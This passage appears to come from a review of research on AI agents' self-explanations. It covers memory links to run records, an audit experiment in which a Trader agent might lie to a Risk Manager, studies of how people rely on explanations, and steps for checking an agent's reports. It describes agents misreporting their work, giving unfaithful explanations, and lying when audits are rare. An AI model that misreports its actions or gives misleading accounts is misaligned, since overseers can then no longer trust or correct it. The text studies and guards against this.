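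The WikiTrace system links each lesson to a summary and the complete record of the run it came from. The agent starts with the lessons. It is instructed to open the linked record whenever an action fails, or when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run.

Across eight sets of tasks, agents scored an average of 90.2 with WikiTrace, 87.0 with the same lessons but no links, and 79.5 with no memory. With WikiTrace, they failed 4.5% of the tasks they usually solved without memory, compared with 6.5% with the lessons alone. Some of these failures are due to chance, since agents that repeated the tasks without memory failed 9.7% of them.

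The links may explain only part of the improvement. Agents without links also weren't told to look anything up, and that instruction could have helped by itself by reminding agents to be careful. In the simulated text worlds, WikiTrace did better than the lessons alone even in runs where the agent opened no record, though its lead was larger when the agent did.

Lee and colleagues measured whether agents completed their tasks, so the experiment shows that correctness improved but doesn't test explanations. Links could still help when a memory product has turned a tentative remark into a flat statement, because the agent could follow the link, recover the doubt and report it. If someone had said something false without expressing doubt, the link would lead back to the same false statement.

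### Auditing an agent's claims

An agent may have less reason to misreport if someone might check its claims. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) tested this with two GPT-4.1 agents. A Trader proposed financial trades and a Risk Manager approved or rejected them. In one condition, the Trader submitted only the trade. In the other, it added a short explanation and up to four claims in a fixed format, such as whether the trade was a hedge or a speculation and whether its risk was within the limit. The Risk Manager audited a proportion of proposals, from none to all, by comparing the claims with the truth.

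The researchers were most interested in trades that came close to the limits without breaking them. With the claims, the Risk Manager approved more than 96% of these trades at every audit rate. Without the claims, it approved about 9% when it never audited and none when it always audited. With the claims, bad trades made up about 1% or less of approvals, even without audits. Checking one randomly chosen claim per audit kept bad approvals as low as checking all four did.

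Much of the difference in approvals follows from the Risk Manager's rules, which required it to reject borderline trades that came without claims. The experiment also had no condition in which the Trader gave an ordinary written explanation, as Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge, so it can't show that checkable claims work better.

It is also doubtful that the threat of audits kept the Trader honest. In the researchers' model, the Trader gains V if a bad trade gets through and loses L if an audit catches it. If p is the chance of being caught, and honest and dishonest claims cost the same to write, lying doesn't pay when:

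p × (V + L) ≥ V

In the condition with the strongest temptation, V was 2 and L was 1, so the Trader's chance of being caught, p, had to be at least two-thirds to make lying not worthwhile. The Risk Manager audited only 30% of proposals, so p could not be higher than 0.3 and lying should have paid. Yet only 0.4% of approved trades were bad. Something other than the risk of being caught must have kept this figure low, perhaps GPT-4.1's usual tendency to report what its prompt contains.

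The experiment shows how checkable claims can help one agent accept another's good proposals. It provides little evidence on faithfulness, because the simulation assigned the Trader a true intent that auditors could look up, and no such record exists for a real agent's reasons.

### How people respond to explanations

Explanations help people decide whether to trust an answer only if they lead people to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 308 people. Each person answered eight hard questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Before answering each one, they read a response from a fictitious model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with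 links to sources. Each person saw every combination once, so half of Theta's answers were right.

The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The last column shows how often people's own final answers were right, averaged across the two conditions.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | People's final answers that were right |
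|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers by 6 percentage points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10 points. Agreement with wrong answers was high overall because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong.

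Explanations also discouraged further questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65.3% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question if it gave no explanation, but only 27.6% did if it gave one. This could be a serious problem for an agent that explains itself in a dialogue, because the user may stop before asking the question that would have revealed the mistake.

People clicked on a source only about a quarter of the time, and some said the links alone made an answer more credible. This experiment used real, relevant sources, and invented or irrelevant ones might have increased trust in wrong answers instead.

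Some explanations helped people spot the error. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or missing. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained such contradictions, and the researchers had not planned them, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that an explanation with specific figures is safer than a vague one. If the laboratory agent mentions that the sample must be used by 15:00, a user has a good chance of noticing that 16:00 is too late.

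### Feeling informed without predicting better

People can also overestimate how well they understand a model after reading its explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people a question and GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict its answer to a related question. Each person predicted once without GPT-4's explanation and once with it. With the explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

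Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people anticipate a model's behaviour, but the gain was only two percentage points and, with so few participants, could be due to chance. Language models making the same kind of prediction gained about 15 to 30 points. The explanation always came second, so some of people's extra confidence may have come from considering the question twice.

The participants' comments suggest that explanations help when they state a rule that applies directly to the new question. Participants sometimes did worse when an explanation contained a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and wrongly inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

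The reader's expertise may matter too. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues asked nine AI experts and 11 laypeople to rate explanations of predictions about loans and diabetes. For each user question, they compared a fixed template with a response written by a language model. The language model was explaining another system's predictions rather than its own, but readers of self-explanations also have to judge a fluent account.

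Experts rated the factual correctness of the language model's responses at 3.82 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5, and that of the templates at 4.54. Laypeople rated the language model's responses at 3.79 and the templates at 3.59, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both groups found the language model's responses more plausible and more useful.

The experts were most critical of the language model when it had to describe a bar chart of the factors behind a prediction. The chart's axis ran in an unusual direction, and the model sometimes ignored the instructions about it and described the bars the wrong way round. Experts rated these responses 2.35 and the templates 4.55. When the prompt contained the relevant domain knowledge as plain text, they rated the two about equally, at 4.60 and 4.52.

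These results are weak evidence about expertise in general. Even the three most consistent raters in each group barely agreed about factual correctness. The experts' knowledge was also in AI, not in loans or diabetes, so the study doesn't show whether a doctor would have caught more medical errors.

### Whether an unfaithful explanation can be useful

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that researchers should judge self-explanations partly by whether they help people make good decisions and act on them, a quality they call actionability. They suggest treating an explanation as an argument for a person to evaluate. In medicine, for example, a model could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor.

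They describe self-explanations as "questionably faithful" but potentially "highly actionable", yet they also warn that people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Both claims can be true if they apply to different actions. A user who only has to keep or cancel one booking can check the agent's argument without knowing what drove the choice. But a developer might read that the agent considered only thawing, and add a reminder about the two-hour limit to its instructions. If the agent actually chose the slot because it was last in the list, the reminder may not prevent the next mistake.

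Herrewijnen and colleagues also acknowledge that a convincing explanation can make a wrong answer look right. In the reliance experiment, explanations did increase agreement with wrong answers. Treating an explanation as an argument protects people only if they can test it, and most of Kim's participants didn't open the sources that would have let them do so. Adding explanations to sources also didn't improve participants' overall accuracy.

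An unfaithful explanation is most useful when it points to facts that the reader can check and is likely to check. A one-sided defence of the agent's choice is poorly suited to this. Asking the agent for the strongest evidence against its choice would probably work better, because coding agents became less overconfident when they had to look for bugs.

### How to question an agent

Nobody seems to have tested a complete procedure for questioning an agent after a dialogue, but the experiments suggest a sensible order. The first step is to ask how confident the agent is, for example by asking for the chance, from 0% to 100%, that the booking is right. This should come before the agent defends its choice, because the defence may influence the number. The user should write the number down but not rely on it yet.

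Next, the user can ask the agent which messages it sent, which tools it used, what came back, and which parts of the task it did not do. Someone should then compare the answer with the log the harness recorded, not with a summary the agent wrote. They should check for both invented actions and important actions that the answer left out.

If the log is too long to check in full, random checks still help. Suppose each report makes ten claims, one of them false, and the user checks three at random. The user has a 30% chance of finding the false claim in a single report, but over ten reports the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Random checks can therefore expose an agent that often misreports its work, but they shouldn't replace a full check of any action that could cause serious harm, such as deleting files.

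The user should test the conclusion without relying on the agent's argument. For the laboratory booking, this means finding the time limit in the protocol and checking the slot against it. When the task is too complex for that, the user can give the original facts to a program or a different model, without mentioning the agent's answer. A new conversation with the same model is easier to arrange but may repeat the same mistake. It also helps not to suggest an answer, since many models change even correct answers under pressure.

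Asking for reasons matters most when the user plans to let the agent make similar decisions again. Specific questions work better for this. The user can test the agent's answer by changing the detail they asked about and running the task several times, because a single run might differ by chance.

The user can compare the agent's recorded confidence with the results. A well-calibrated agent that claims 95% confidence in each of 20 bookings would get four or more wrong less than 2% of the time, assuming the errors are independent, so four mistakes are good evidence that an agent is overconfident. The user should keep separate counts for different kinds of task, because an agent that is well calibrated on meeting-room bookings may be overconfident about thawed samples.
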